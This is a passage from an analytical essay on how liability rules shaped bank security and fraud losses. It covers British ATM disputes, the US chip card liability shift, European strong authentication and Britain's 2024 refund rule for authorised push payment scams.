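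Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000) explain in *Electronic Commerce* that, under English law, the Bills of Exchange Act 1882 made a bank refund a cheque with a forged signature, however good the forgery and however careful the bank. Banks could decide how closely to check signatures because they bore the cost of their mistakes, and they still found current accounts worth offering. No such statute covered cash machines, so the banks' own terms applied. A voluntary code adopted in 1992 limited the customer's loss to £50 unless she had been "grossly negligent". In practice this gave her little protection, because the banks tended to assume that any disputed withdrawal involved the real card and PIN, and therefore either collusion or gross negligence.

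More than 2,000 customers joined a group action against the banks in 1992. Arthur (2005) reports in *How ATM fraud nearly brought down British banking* that the banks' payments association responded in April 1993 by applying the £50 limit to disputed withdrawals. A month later, he writes, the banks' solicitors admitted in court, one after another, that the banks' systems were not infallible. His account relies heavily on papers that the customers' former barrister filed to claim his fees.

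The banks had already begun to raise their error figures. In June 1992 a Treasury minister put the rate at no more than two in three million transactions, but under pressure from the litigation the banks admitted to higher rates in stages, reaching one in 34,000, or about 30,000 errors a year on about a billion withdrawals. Anderson guessed that the true rate was about one in 10,000.

### The prosecution of John Munden

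Some disputes led to criminal charges. In 1985 a teenage girl pleaded guilty to stealing £40 from her father after her lawyer told her she had no defence. It later emerged that there had been no theft and that the bank had made a clerical error. By the early 1990s defence lawyers had learned to demand the bank's security manuals, audit reports and records of other complaints. Anderson describes two cases, against Norma Hendy and Philip De Mott, in which the banks refused and the prosecutions failed.

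John Munden, a police constable with 19 years' service, came home from a holiday in September 1992 to find his account at the Halifax Building Society empty. He disputed six withdrawals totalling £460. The Halifax was satisfied that its system was secure and reported him for attempted fraud. Anderson (1994), the defence's expert witness, recounts the trial in *Card Fraud and Computer Evidence*. The Halifax had between 150 and 200 other unresolved transactions. The manager who gave its technical evidence had written the original system in 1971 and had investigated none of them. The magistrates nevertheless convicted Munden in February 1994, and the police suspended him.

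Before the appeal, the prosecution produced a report in which the Halifax's accountants vouched for its systems. The court ordered the Halifax to give Anderson access so that he could test their claim. He tried for nine months to get it, without success, as he reports in the RISKS Digest (1996). The judge then refused to admit any of the prosecution's computer evidence. He acquitted Munden on 8 July 1996, and nobody ever established who had taken the money.

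A similar prosecution took place more than a decade later. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Justice, in one case at least* (2008) describes the trial of Jane Badger, another police employee, who had disputed cash machine debits with the bank Egg. The judge found that she had no case to answer.

### How the thieves got in

For *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the literature. He concluded that most cash machine fraud came from blunders in how banks built and ran their systems. Designers had prepared for skilled codebreakers, but ordinary thieves exploited simpler mistakes. Some banks printed full account numbers on receipts, so a thief who had watched a customer enter her PIN could pick up her receipt and forge her card. One small institution accidentally gave every customer the same PIN. Another bank's losses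 rose tenfold after it stopped requiring two employees to jointly control unissued cards and PINs.

Denying every claim made such failures harder to find, because banks that turned complainants away had no central record of complaints in which to spot a pattern. Denying claims also encouraged theft by bank staff, who knew that nobody would believe the customer. One clerk issued himself an extra card on a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200, and the bank found out only because he confessed. This was moral hazard inside the bank, since managers could neglect a weakness while customers paid for it.

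British bankers feared a different moral hazard, telling Anderson that an American refund rule would bring an avalanche of false claims. He replied with an estimate from a 1991 trade article that false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. Banks cannot count the false claims they fail to detect, however, and an average that includes many small banks may hide heavier losses at large ones. If the estimate held for each of the roughly 10,000 American banks then in the Visa and Mastercard networks, the total would be $150 million a year. Still, American banks operated under the rule without the flood of false claims that British bankers predicted. Daily withdrawal limits probably helped by capping what a false claimant could gain, so the figure is a poor guide to false claims under Britain's 2024 refund rule, which covers much larger payments.

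### Who bought the security modules

A hardware security module is a small computer in a tamper-resistant case. It stores the secret keys that a bank uses to create and check PINs, so the bank's programmers never see a key or a PIN in readable form. A bank can do the same encryption in ordinary software, but a programmer may then be able to extract the key and forge cards for any account.

Anderson found that British banks and building societies used hardware security modules, while most American banks encrypted PINs in software. He had expected American banks to spend more on security because they were liable for fraud. He reasoned that an American bank gained only the protection the module actually provided, and usually decided that this was not worth the price. A British bank could also use the module to answer a customer's complaint, arguing that its staff could not have learned her PIN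 and that she must be to blame. He concluded that the real function of the modules was "due diligence rather than security".

If Anderson was right, the British banks' freedom from liability led them to buy more equipment, but for the wrong purpose. In high-risk areas such as New York and Los Angeles, American banks installed cameras at cash machines to settle disputes. A photograph can support either side, but the British banks used their modules only to support a denial. In an email that Moss (1994) reproduced in *Request for IBM mainframe programmer*, Anderson warned that British banks might never need to buy encryption hardware again, even for this purpose, if the Halifax won against Munden despite its software encryption.

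The finding contradicts the idea that more liability means more spending on security, but it is consistent with Shavell's model, in which an American bank would have been right not to buy a security module if it had too little fraud to justify the price. The model leaves out the value of security equipment as evidence in disputes. Banks could buy deepfake detectors for the same purpose. A bank that can reject claims might buy a poor detector just to tell customers that the disputed call had passed, while a bank that has to refund them would want to know how many fakes the detector missed.

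### Weaknesses in the comparison

The evidence on the modules is thin. For the United States, Anderson relied on salesmen, who told him that only 300 processing centres had installed one by late 1990, when at least 1,000 banks did their own processing. He gave no count for Britain. The Halifax does not fit the pattern well, because it encrypted its own customers' PINs in software. It had bought a module in 1987, when it joined Visa, but used it mainly for transactions involving other banks. Visa and Mastercard expected their members to have modules, which may explain many of the British purchases. But they expected the same of American members, so this cannot by itself explain the difference between the countries.

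Anderson argued in 1994 that British banks bought more security modules than American banks, and bank size might explain the difference. A module was a large fixed cost for the thousands of small banks in the United States, while the few big institutions that dominated British banking could spread the cost over millions of accounts. Anderson did not claim in his 1993 paper that British banks bought more of the hardware. He wrote there that American liability had helped to promote cryptography and video as security technologies.

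The evidence also doesn't show whether the American rule reduced fraud or displaced it. Neither paper has comparable loss figures for the two countries, and a bank that blamed customers for disputed withdrawals would not have counted them as fraud. Britain's recorded losses could therefore have been lower because its banks rejected so many claims. Anderson's cases also came largely from litigation, which would overrepresent the banks' worst conduct. The evidence on how banks treated complaints is much firmer. American banks generally had to refund a customer unless they could prove their case, while British banks could refuse and wait to see whether the customer sued.

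### How British law changed

Suing a bank remained risky. Alain Job sued the Halifax over eight withdrawals in February 2006 that had cost him £2,100, according to Leyden's *Judge backs Halifax in chip and PIN clone case*. In June 2009 the judge ruled for the bank. Finextra's *Court sides with Halifax in chip card clone case* reports that the judge relied on printed log files as evidence that the machines had read the chip on Job's real card. The court ordered Job to pay £15,000 of the bank's costs, about seven times his loss, according to Anderson's *The Bank Fraud Resource Page*.

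Five months later, the Payment Services Regulations 2009 brought Britain much closer to the American rule. They implemented a European directive that required the payment provider to prove that it had authenticated and correctly recorded a disputed payment, and that no technical fault had affected it. A record that someone had used the card and PIN was no longer necessarily enough to show that the customer had authorised the payment or been grossly negligent. Unless the provider could show one or the other, it had to refund the customer immediately, less at most £50. New regulations in 2017 lowered that maximum to £35, generally required the refund by the end of the next business day, and required providers to give evidence when they alleged fraud or gross negligence.

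Anderson complained that Britain was not honouring the directive in practice, because banks still insisted that their systems were secure and the financial ombudsman routinely sided with them. The law also kept the exception for gross negligence, so a British customer who writes her PIN on her card may have to bear the whole loss. An American who does the same loses no more than $50 if she reports the theft promptly.

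## The chip card liability shift

The cash machine rules of the 1980s left the card itself unchanged, and anyone with the right equipment could copy it. In October 2015 the American card networks made the division of losses from copied cards between banks and shops depend on whether each side had adopted the chip. Shops installed millions of chip terminals, and counterfeit fraud fell, at least for a few years. Online card fraud rose over the same period, though criminals switching from copied cards may explain only part of the rise.

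### Stripes and cryptograms

A magnetic stripe holds the card number, the expiry date and a short security code, which stay the same each time the card is read. A criminal can hide a reader, called a skimmer, in the card slot of a cash machine or fuel pump, record the stripe's data and write them onto a blank card. A terminal cannot distinguish the copy from the original because both stripes hold the same data.

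A chip is a small computer that holds a secret key, which the bank that issued the card also knows. At each purchase the terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number. The chip adds a counter, which goes up by one every time, and computes a short code called a cryptogram. In simplified form this is

*C = MAC(K; amount, date, random number, counter)*,

where *K* is the key and MAC, a message authentication code, is a function that nobody can compute without the key. The terminal passes the details and the cryptogram to the bank, which repeats the calculation and checks that the results agree. A thief who records *C* has only a code for a purchase that has already happened. At the next shop the random number and the counter will be different, and he cannot compute a new code because the key never leaves the chip.

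The system has had flaws. Anderson lists a "pre-play" attack that criminals have used since 2014, in which a customer who thinks she is making one small payment authorises several large ones, which the criminals submit one at a time. But the attack requires a crooked merchant and the real card, and is much harder than copying a stripe. The larger gap is that the chip protects only purchases that use it. American chip cards kept their stripes so they would work in older terminals, and online shoppers type in the card number.

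### Who paid after October 2015

Before the change, the issuing bank generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. Shops therefore had little reason to buy chip terminals, since the savings would have gone to the banks. Banks would have gained little from issuing chip cards while shops still read the magnetic stripe.

In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced a rule that would take effect on 1 October 2015. A merchant would bear the loss from fraud if the bank had issued a chip card and the merchant's terminal could not read the chip (Hayashi 2025, *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*). In every other case the bank would still pay.

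| Card the bank issued | Merchant's terminal | Who bears a counterfeit loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Bank |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Bank |
| Chip | Stripe only | Merchant |
| Chip | Reads chips | Bank |

A bank could now shift losses to stripe-only shops by putting chips in its cards, and a shop could shift them back by buying a chip terminal. The rule was also easy to apply because it depended on whether the terminal could read a chip, not on how much care was reasonable. It did not require every shop to upgrade, so a café that saw one counterfeit card every few years might sensibly keep its old terminal and accept the occasional loss.

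Most networks applied the same principle to lost and stolen cards, according to EMV Connection's *Understanding Fraud Liability for EMV Contact and Contactless Transactions in the U.S.* (2019). (EMV, short for Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the technical standard for chip cards.) Petrol stations had until October 2020 to upgrade their pumps. Cardholders kept the protection they already had. The banks collected from merchants through chargebacks, which reverse payments merchants have already received (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, 2018).

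At first the rule mostly shifted losses from banks to merchants, because banks issued chip cards faster than shops installed terminals. According to American Banker's *Post-EMV Chargebacks Show No Sign of Slowing Down* (2016), thousands of merchants reported a rise in chargebacks in early 2016, and for many the number far exceeded expectations. Merchants then adopted chip terminals quickly. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that Visa counted 392,000 merchant locations that accepted chip cards when the migration began and more than 3.5 million by December 2018. Payments made with a chip card at a working chip terminal were less than 5 per cent of in-person card payments in 2015, and nearly 90 per cent by 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards.

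### Counterfeit fraud in American shops

The best early figures come from a Federal Reserve survey of the card networks. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) compares 2015 with 2016, excluding cash machine withdrawals.

| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | $3.05bn | $2.62bn | −14% |
| All in-person fraud | $3.68bn | $2.91bn | −21% |
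| All remote fraud, mostly online | $3.40bn | $4.57bn | +35% |
| Total | $7.07bn | $7.48bn | +6% |

People also spent more on their cards in 2016, so fraud per $100 spent hardly changed, going from 13.6 cents in 2015 to 13.5 cents in 2016. The 2015 baseline is imperfect because the new rule applied in the last three months of that year. Gerdes and colleagues also warn against inferring much from two years of data.

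Chips may not explain all of the fall in fraud in shops. The Federal Reserve's data tables for the same study show that in-person fraud on payments made without a chip also fell, from 12.1 to 9.8 cents per $100. The rate for chip payments in 2016 was only a little lower, at 8.1 cents. The shops with the most fraud may have upgraded first, so that those still using the stripe in 2016 were the safer ones. The survey cannot distinguish this from a general fall in fraud unrelated to chips.

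Visa's own figures are more impressive, but the highest ones cover only merchants that accepted chips, so they leave out any fraud that thieves took to shops still using magnetic stripes. Between September 2015 and December 2018, counterfeit fraud fell by 76 per cent at merchants that accepted chips, but by 49 per cent overall. An earlier Visa figure of 80 per cent, which PYMNTS also reported, likewise covered only merchants that had upgraded.

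On some debit cards the improvement didn't last. Hayashi estimates that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which traditionally relied on signatures, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person debit spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents in 2021. On the networks that grew out of cash machine systems and mostly use PINs, the rate rose from 3.2 to 4.4 cents and then fell to 1.7 over the same years. In France and Australia the rate for all cards was about 0.1 cents in 2021. Hayashi had to infer how much of the American banks' debit spending took place in person, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

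Hayashi suspects that skimming is part of the reason. A criminal can copy a card's stripe onto another card with a deliberately damaged chip, and a chip terminal that cannot read the chip may fall back to the stripe. Banks generally bear these losses, so a merchant who has bought the terminal has little financial reason to refuse the card. Phishing-resistant logins could have the same weakness if a bank still lets customers who say they have lost their device sign in with a texted code.

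By 2021 merchants on the Visa-type networks were losing 7.9 cents per $100 of in-person debit spending, compared with 4.3 cents for banks. Cardholders' losses had risen to 2.5 cents, although neither regulations nor network rules had made cardholders more liable. Hayashi suggests that cardholders may have become slower to report fraud, or banks stricter about refunds, but she cannot tell which from her data.

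### How much of the fraud moved online

Between 2015 and 2016, remote card fraud rose by $1.17 billion, while in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion. At the 2015 remote fraud rate of 15.5 cents per $100, growth in online shopping would have added a little under $0.4 billion. The other $0.8 billion came from a rise in the rate to 18.7 cents. That is close to the fall in in-person fraud, as we would expect if fraud had moved from shops to remote purchases, although a match in one year could be a coincidence.

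A later analysis by the Kansas City Fed found that remote debit fraud was already rising before chip cards arrived. The rate on PIN-based networks rose from 2.1 cents per $100 in 2013 to 8.5 cents in 2015, increased by less than 3 cents over the next two years, and then declined. The analysis suggests that criminals had little need to move online while they could still defraud people in shops. Thefts of card data from retailers had also made stolen numbers plentiful.

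Australia offers clearer evidence that fraud moves to whatever remains unprotected. Douglas King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, an Atlanta Fed paper, reports that liability for fraud in Australian shops shifted in April 2013 or April 2014, depending on the network. Counterfeit fraud then rose because criminals kept using copied stripes at cash machines, which had until the end of 2016 to adopt chips. In 2017, the year after that deadline, counterfeit fraud fell to its lowest level since the migration began. Remote fraud rose sharply in 2014 and by 2017 made up 85 per cent of all Australian card fraud.

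### Chip and PIN in Britain

Britain's liability shift took effect in January 2005, a decade before that of the United States, and from February 2006 shops generally required a PIN with a chip card. By the payments industry's count, counterfeit losses rose from about £130 million in 2004 to about £170 million in 2008, as criminals used magnetic stripes copied from British cards in countries that still accepted them. Losses on remote purchases more than doubled over the same period, from about £150 million to about £330 million.

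Counterfeit losses then fell to £47.6 million in 2010 and £24.2 million in 2017. Douglas King attributes part of the later decline to the spread of chip terminals abroad, especially in the United States. If he is right, American merchants' new terminals also saved British banks money, a benefit the American liability rule did not take into account. Total British card fraud still rose by 55 per cent between 2010 and 2017, to £566 million, £409 million of it remote fraud. Card spending grew even faster, so fraud fell from 7.4 to 7.0 pence per £100 spent.

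The PIN was supposed to stop thieves from using stolen cards, and Gerdes and colleagues found much less fraud on American in-person payments that used a PIN. But British losses on lost and stolen cards rose from £44 million in 2010 to £92 million in 2017, though they were still small compared with losses from remote fraud.

Anderson complained that banks could now treat the PIN as evidence against customers in shop disputes, as they had in disputes over cash machines. In 2010 he and his colleagues showed that this evidence could be wrong. They placed a small device between a stolen card and the terminal, which made the terminal accept any PIN while the card behaved as if the customer were signing. The shop's receipt would then record that the PIN had been verified, even though the thief didn't know the card's PIN.

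### Strong customer authentication in Europe

The European Union responded to remote fraud by making strong customer authentication a legal duty under its second Payment Services Directive. Customers must give at least two independent proofs of identity, drawn from something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The duty formally applied from September 2019, but most national regulators gave online card payments until the end of 2020 or later to comply. For a remote payment, the authentication code must also be specific to the amount and the payee. This is close to what a chip does in a shop, and it prevents a thief from reusing the code for a different payment.

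The liability rules follow the same principle as the American chip rule. If the customer's payment provider does not require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. If the merchant or its provider does not accept strong authentication, it must compensate the customer's provider. Providers may skip the check for some payments, such as small contactless purchases and online payments that their software rates as low-risk, but they then take on the liability.

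The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, has the latest results for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In 2024, the fraud rate on card payments within the area was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For payments to recipients outside the area, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

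These comparisons are not experiments, because providers choose which payments to exempt. If they exempt the safest ones, the figures understate the benefit of the check. The best-known figure, a card fraud rate 17 times higher for payments outside the EEA than for domestic ones, probably overstates the benefit. Even payments outside the EEA that used strong authentication had much more fraud than those inside, so something else about foreign payments must also raise fraud. Remote payments still account for 83 per cent of card fraud but only about 28 per cent of card spending.

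Bank transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it. The EBA and ECB attribute this to providers exempting payments that attract little fraud, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. But criminals are also deceiving customers into passing the check for them. Such manipulation of the payer accounted for 65 per cent of transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74 per cent in 2024, while total transfer fraud grew by 24 per cent to €2.5 billion. Fraud by manipulation therefore grew by roughly €0.5 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly. In announcing the report, the EBA (2025) said that strong authentication still worked against the frauds it was designed to stop, but that manipulation would need new measures.

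Customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses on transfers in 2024, compared with 38 per cent on cards. The EBA and ECB suggest that some providers may be treating every authenticated payment as authorised. This resembles the British complaint about PINs. But a deceived customer often did approve the payment, so better evidence of who approved it would not help her.

### Would the rule have worked without the chip?

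Chip cards were already well established when the American rule took effect. All French banks were issuing them by 1994, two decades before most American shops could read one. American banks and shops lacked a reason to adopt the chip at about the same time, and the card networks could supply one without legislation because they had contracts with both. In late 2013 thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from Target, a large American retailer, which gave banks and shops another reason to hurry. But the deadline, the chargebacks and the rapid growth in terminals make it hard to believe that the rule had no effect.

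Without the chip, the rule would probably have done little except move losses from banks to shops. Cashiers could have asked for identification or refused suspicious customers, but they could not have recognised a good copy of a magnetic stripe. The closest test is online card fraud, for which merchants are generally liable, as Hayashi and colleagues note. This fraud kept growing in the United States, though liability may have limited it, since merchants did buy software to screen orders. In France, by contrast, remote card fraud fell in 2016 and 2017. In those years, 73 per cent of merchants supported 3-D Secure, a system that lets the customer's bank check her identity during an online purchase, and nearly all cardholders had a strong way to prove their identity.

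A liability shift can also spread a bad technology. Merchants that used Verified by Visa, an early version of 3-D Secure, could pass most fraud losses to the card's issuer. Shoppers had to enter a password in a form inside the shop's web page, where they could not easily check who was requesting it. Anderson calls the system an example of how "a poor design can win out" when the incentives to deploy it are strong.

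For stolen logins, passkeys are comparable to the chip. Anyone can check whether a bank offers them, so a rule could make banks that don't offer them pay for losses from stolen logins. Deepfake detectors are a much worse basis for such a rule because their error rates vary widely.

Cryptography can still stop some impersonation if the person being impersonated has a key that the target can check. A company could require its finance chief to approve large transfers with a hardware key, so that even a convincing fake video of him could not release the money. Monzo, a British bank, shows customers in its app whether its staff are on the phone to them. Neither method helps someone whose caller claims to be a police officer, or whose online fiancé asks for money, because she has no key to check and intends to make the payment.

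## Britain's mandatory refunds for deceived payers

Since 7 October 2024, British payment providers have had to refund most consumers tricked into sending money to fraudsters. Providers began spending more on detecting suspicious payments and accounts. Over the next year, losses to these authorised push payment (APP) scams on Britain's main payment network were about a fifth lower than in 2023. The rule probably caused part of that fall, but losses had begun to drop before it took effect, and two other anti-fraud measures started in the same month. The banking industry's latest figures show losses rising.

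### The voluntary code of 2019

British banks first accepted some responsibility for these losses voluntarily. The payments regulator convened a group of industry and consumer representatives, which produced the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code in May 2019. Banks that signed it promised to refund victims unless an exception applied, such as when the customer had taken too little notice of a warning. They also agreed to watch for scams and to stop criminals from using their accounts to receive the proceeds. By 2022 the code covered about 90 per cent of relevant transactions.

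According to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), signatories to the code refunded 68 per cent of the money their customers lost in 2023, and other providers refunded 17 per cent. The second figure rises to 48 per cent if it includes TSB, a bank that offered its own refund guarantee instead of signing. Average losses were also almost four times lower on transactions that the code covered, but this is weak evidence that the code reduced fraud, because banks with few scams would have had the least to refund if they signed.

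The code did not cover customers of firms that had not signed it, and Frontier Economics reports that even the signatories applied it very differently. The receiving bank generally paid nothing, even though it had opened the mule account and could see money arriving from strangers and leaving soon afterwards.

### How the 2024 rule works

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 required the regulator to make refunds compulsory on Faster Payments, the network that carries most British bank transfers, usually within seconds. The Bank of England made similar rules for CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments. The rules cover individuals, charities with an income below £1 million, and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, so a firm the size of Arup would not qualify for a refund.

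A victim has 13 months from the payment to report the scam to her own provider. The provider then has five business days to refund her, though it can pause that deadline while it gathers information. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it need not refund more than £85,000 per claim. It then claims half of the refund from the provider that received the money. If a customer loses £10,000, her bank can deduct £100, pay her £9,900 and recover £4,950 from the provider that received the money.

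Under the "standard of caution", the customer must take notice of her provider's warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the provider's questions and agree to a police report if asked. The provider can refuse a refund only if it shows that she failed to do one of these things through gross negligence. It cannot apply this standard, or the £100 excess, to a customer whose personal circumstances made her especially vulnerable and affected her ability to protect herself from the scam.

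The rule excludes payments to foreign accounts, payments for unlawful purposes and ordinary disputes with traders, such as a complaint about poor building work. It also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a customer's own accounts. If a fraudster persuades a victim to move money to her own account at a second bank and pay him from there, the rule covers the payment to him, but she has no right to a refund if she instead buys cryptocurrency and sends him that.

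The equal split gave every provider a reason to look for mule accounts among its own customers, but it also weakened each side's reason to act alone. Suppose a control at the sending bank costs £1 million and would prevent £1.6 million of refunds. The bank saves only £800,000, because other providers would have paid the other half, so it has no financial reason to buy the control even though it would prevent more in refunds than it costs. This is Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's "tragedy of common safety". A bank that had signed the code may even have become less liable for its customers' outgoing payments. If it used to refund 68p of every pound at its own expense and now refunds 88p but recovers half, its cost has fallen to 44p.

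### What providers bought

The regulator commissioned Frontier, an economics consultancy, to evaluate the rule. Frontier collected monthly data from 23 providers, which were required to supply it and together handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments. It also received 15 responses to a voluntary survey and held 25 interviews with providers, consumer groups, fraud technology firms and others.

Most providers had improved the systems that monitor outgoing payments since April 2023. Some no longer relied on simple limits on payment size and also considered the customer's risk and the likely type of scam. Many added more specific warnings, tighter payment controls or specialist teams who talked to customers in high-risk cases to convince them they were dealing with a fraudster. To find mule accounts, providers built or bought software that profiles account holders and monitors incoming payments.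 Fewer reported measures to stop stolen money from moving on to a second mule account. Twelve of the 23 providers used outside suppliers for some of this work. The tools were designed to detect suspicious payments, accounts and behaviour rather than cloned voices.

One firm that had never signed the code told Frontier that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment". After the firm estimated how much it might have to refund, its chief executive led a review of its controls. The firm introduced new machine-learning models, a way to hold risky payments, closer monitoring of incoming money and clearer messages from the payee-name check. It reported losses about 50 per cent below its own forecast, although it was handling many more payments. Frontier does not say how the firm made that forecast.

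Former signatories more often said the rule sped up work they had already planned, except on mule accounts, for which they had not previously been liable. One signatory said that without the rule it would not have made major changes to its mule controls while another large programme was under way.

This is unusually direct evidence that liability can create demand for detection. It is more believable because the banks want other industries to share the cost of refunds and have little reason to praise the rule. These providers were trying to prevent losses, whereas Anderson thought British banks in the 1980s bought security modules mainly to rebut complaints.

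Liability has been less effective at getting providers to share data in real time. As with payee-name checks, early members gain little until others join, and smaller firms may face higher costs relative to the benefit. Efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

Publicity achieved even less. Since October 2023 the regulator has published how much fraud the largest banks suffer and how much of it they refund. Frontier found no clear evidence that banks with poor results lost more customers. They would have lost more if customers were as well informed as those in Shavell's example. Providers said they used the figures mainly to compare themselves with competitors.

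### Did the rule reduce losses?

Frontier compared scams from the rule's first year with those from April to December 2023, before the regulator published its final policy. It left out the months in between, when firms were already preparing. It also counted only scams that victims reported within six months, because slower reports of the newer scams had not yet come in. After adjusting for a yearly summer peak, it found that monthly losses were 21 per cent lower, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of low-value scams.

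The rule applied to all providers at once, so Frontier had no control group and compared firms with one another instead. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud before the rule cut them by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by 23 per cent at most. For outgoing fraud, the five worst firms achieved reductions of 43 to 88 per cent, while the five best ranged from a 36 per cent fall to a 64 per cent rise. Frontier considers the rule a key cause of the overall fall because the firms with the most to lose improved the most.

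There are other explanations for this pattern. Firms with unusually high fraud in one year tend to have less in the next, even if nothing changes, because some of the excess was bad luck. The worst firms also often had the least developed controls, so they could improve quickly by copying others. Many smaller providers also had to introduce payee-name checks by October 2024. Frontier thinks this matters little, because the largest banks already offered the checks and covered about 90 per cent of transactions. But providers outside the voluntary code tended to have the highest fraud rates, so checks at smaller firms could matter more than those firms' share of payments suggests. The power to delay suspicious payments also took effect in October 2024.

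APP losses were already falling before any provider owed a refund under the rule. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* summarises the regulator's figures, which put losses in the first half of 2024 at £145 million, 18 per cent below the first half of 2023. Firms may have been preparing for the rule, as the one whose chief executive led a review evidently did. But losses had also fallen between 2021 and 2023, by UK Finance's count, so some of the decline might have continued without the rule.

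When the Payment Systems Regulator announced the evaluation, it said losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy". Frontier wrote that the rule drove the fall "at least partially" and that it could not be definitive about the size of the effect. The evidence supports Frontier's more cautious wording, because it is much stronger on what providers did than on how much fraud they prevented by doing it.

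### Why the industry's figures rose

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) seems to contradict the evaluation, because it reports that APP losses rose 19 per cent in 2025. It also revises the change in losses for 2024 from the 2 per cent fall first reported to a 5 per cent rise.

| Year | All APP losses | Investment scams | All other APP scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £583m | £172m | £412m |
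| 2022 | £485m | £114m | £371m |
| 2023 | £460m | £108m | £352m |
| 2024 | £484m | £158m | £326m |
| 2025 | £576m | £221m | £355m |

Much of the conflict arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the provider closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim makes the payment. People may believe in a fake investment for a long time. Frontier cites an average delay of up to 18 months before they report it, which means many of the claims that providers closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule. That figure comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, whose clients may have slower or more difficult cases than most. Even so, investment scams account for nearly all of the increase since 2023. When Frontier removed them and arranged its data by claim date, the two sources broadly agreed.

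This explanation is incomplete. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total was about the same in 2025 as in 2023. That total includes foreign payments and larger companies, which the rule does not cover. Consumers' losses on foreign payments rose by an estimated £39 million over those two years. Excluding that increase would still leave a fall of only about a tenth, half of Frontier's estimate. However, some claims from 2025 concerned older payments.

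The 2026 figures are harder to reconcile with a lasting fall. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose 22 per cent to £316 million in the first half of the year, and that cases rose 25 per cent. Investment scams made up £126 million of the losses. In the first half of 2025 they made up £98 million of £257.5 million, according to PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%*. Losses from all other scams rose from about £160 million to £190 million, which a backlog of old investment scams cannot explain. Some of the increase may be in payments the rule doesn't cover, but the first year's improvement may also have faded.

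The mix of scams has also changed. Some scams redirect a payment meant for someone else, including those in which a criminal poses as the victim's bank, the police or a chief executive. Losses to these fell from about £160 million in 2024 to £139 million in 2025, which UK Finance credits to investment in prevention and customer education. Losses rose by 35 per cent, to £437 million, for scams in which the victim pays the intended person, such as a fake seller or romantic partner. Payee-name checks and warnings do little against these. UK Finance has no separate category for AI, and a deepfake of a celebrity promoting a fund would count as an investment scam. The fall in impersonation losses therefore does not show that deepfakes have become less of a problem.

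### The balance of costs and benefits

Frontier estimates that providers' total spending on refunds did not change, because losses fell but providers refunded a larger share of them. Their other costs rose by £44 million to £56 million a year. Detection and prevention accounted for £31 million to £42 million of the increase, and most of the rest went on handling claims, disputes and reporting.

| Item | Value per year |
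|---|---|
| Fall in APP losses that Frontier observed | +£73m |
| Providers' extra costs | −£44m to −£56m |
| **Net benefit on these figures** | **+£17m to +£29m** |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +£18m |
| Rise in foreign scams, if the rule caused all of it | −£39m |
| **Net benefit with both adjustments** | **−£4m to +£8m** |

The table leaves out an estimated £39 million a year in higher refunds. These move a loss from the customer to the provider but do not change its size.

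The first net benefit is correct only if the rule caused the whole £73 million fall. The rule must have caused at least 60 to 77 per cent of the fall for the benefits to cover the providers' extra costs. If it caused only half, costs exceed benefits by £8 million to £20 million. However, Frontier considers its estimate conservative because online payments and fraudsters' use of AI were growing, so losses might have risen without the rule. If they would have risen 10 per cent from their 2023 level, the benefit would be about £35 million larger. Providers might also have spent some of the money anyway, in which case the rule cost less than the table shows.

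The £18 million adjustment is doubtful because Frontier assumes that slowly discovered scams fell as much as the others. Its reason is that these scams tend to be larger, which gives providers more incentive to prevent them. But many are investment scams, and if victims take 18 months on average to report one, many will miss the 13-month deadline and their providers will owe them nothing. The cap and the exclusion of cryptocurrency further weaken providers' incentive.

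Frontier did not estimate the cost of delays to honest payments. The regulator had earlier put it at £6 million to £25 million a year, and subtracting that would leave a net benefit of between −£29 million and +£2 million. The table also leaves out victims' distress. Frontier estimates that there were 34,800 fewer scams a year. In a survey for the regulator, 85 per cent of victims reported long-term effects, so about 29,600 people a year may have avoided them. Avoiding that harm could easily be worth more than the few million pounds that separate a net cost from a net benefit.

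### Caution, displacement and delay

There is little sign that customers became reckless because they could expect a refund, as some people predicted before the rule. Providers rejected only about 3 per cent of claims, by value, because the customer had been careless, and 0.5 per cent because they had confirmed that the customer was lying about being a victim. These figures probably understate both problems, because providers told Frontier that the caution standard was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove.

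A survey in January 2025 provides better evidence. Only 24 per cent of consumers knew of the rule, and the rest could not have taken less care because of it. Moral hazard could still increase as more people learn of the rule, though customers of the main banks already had a good chance of a refund under the code.

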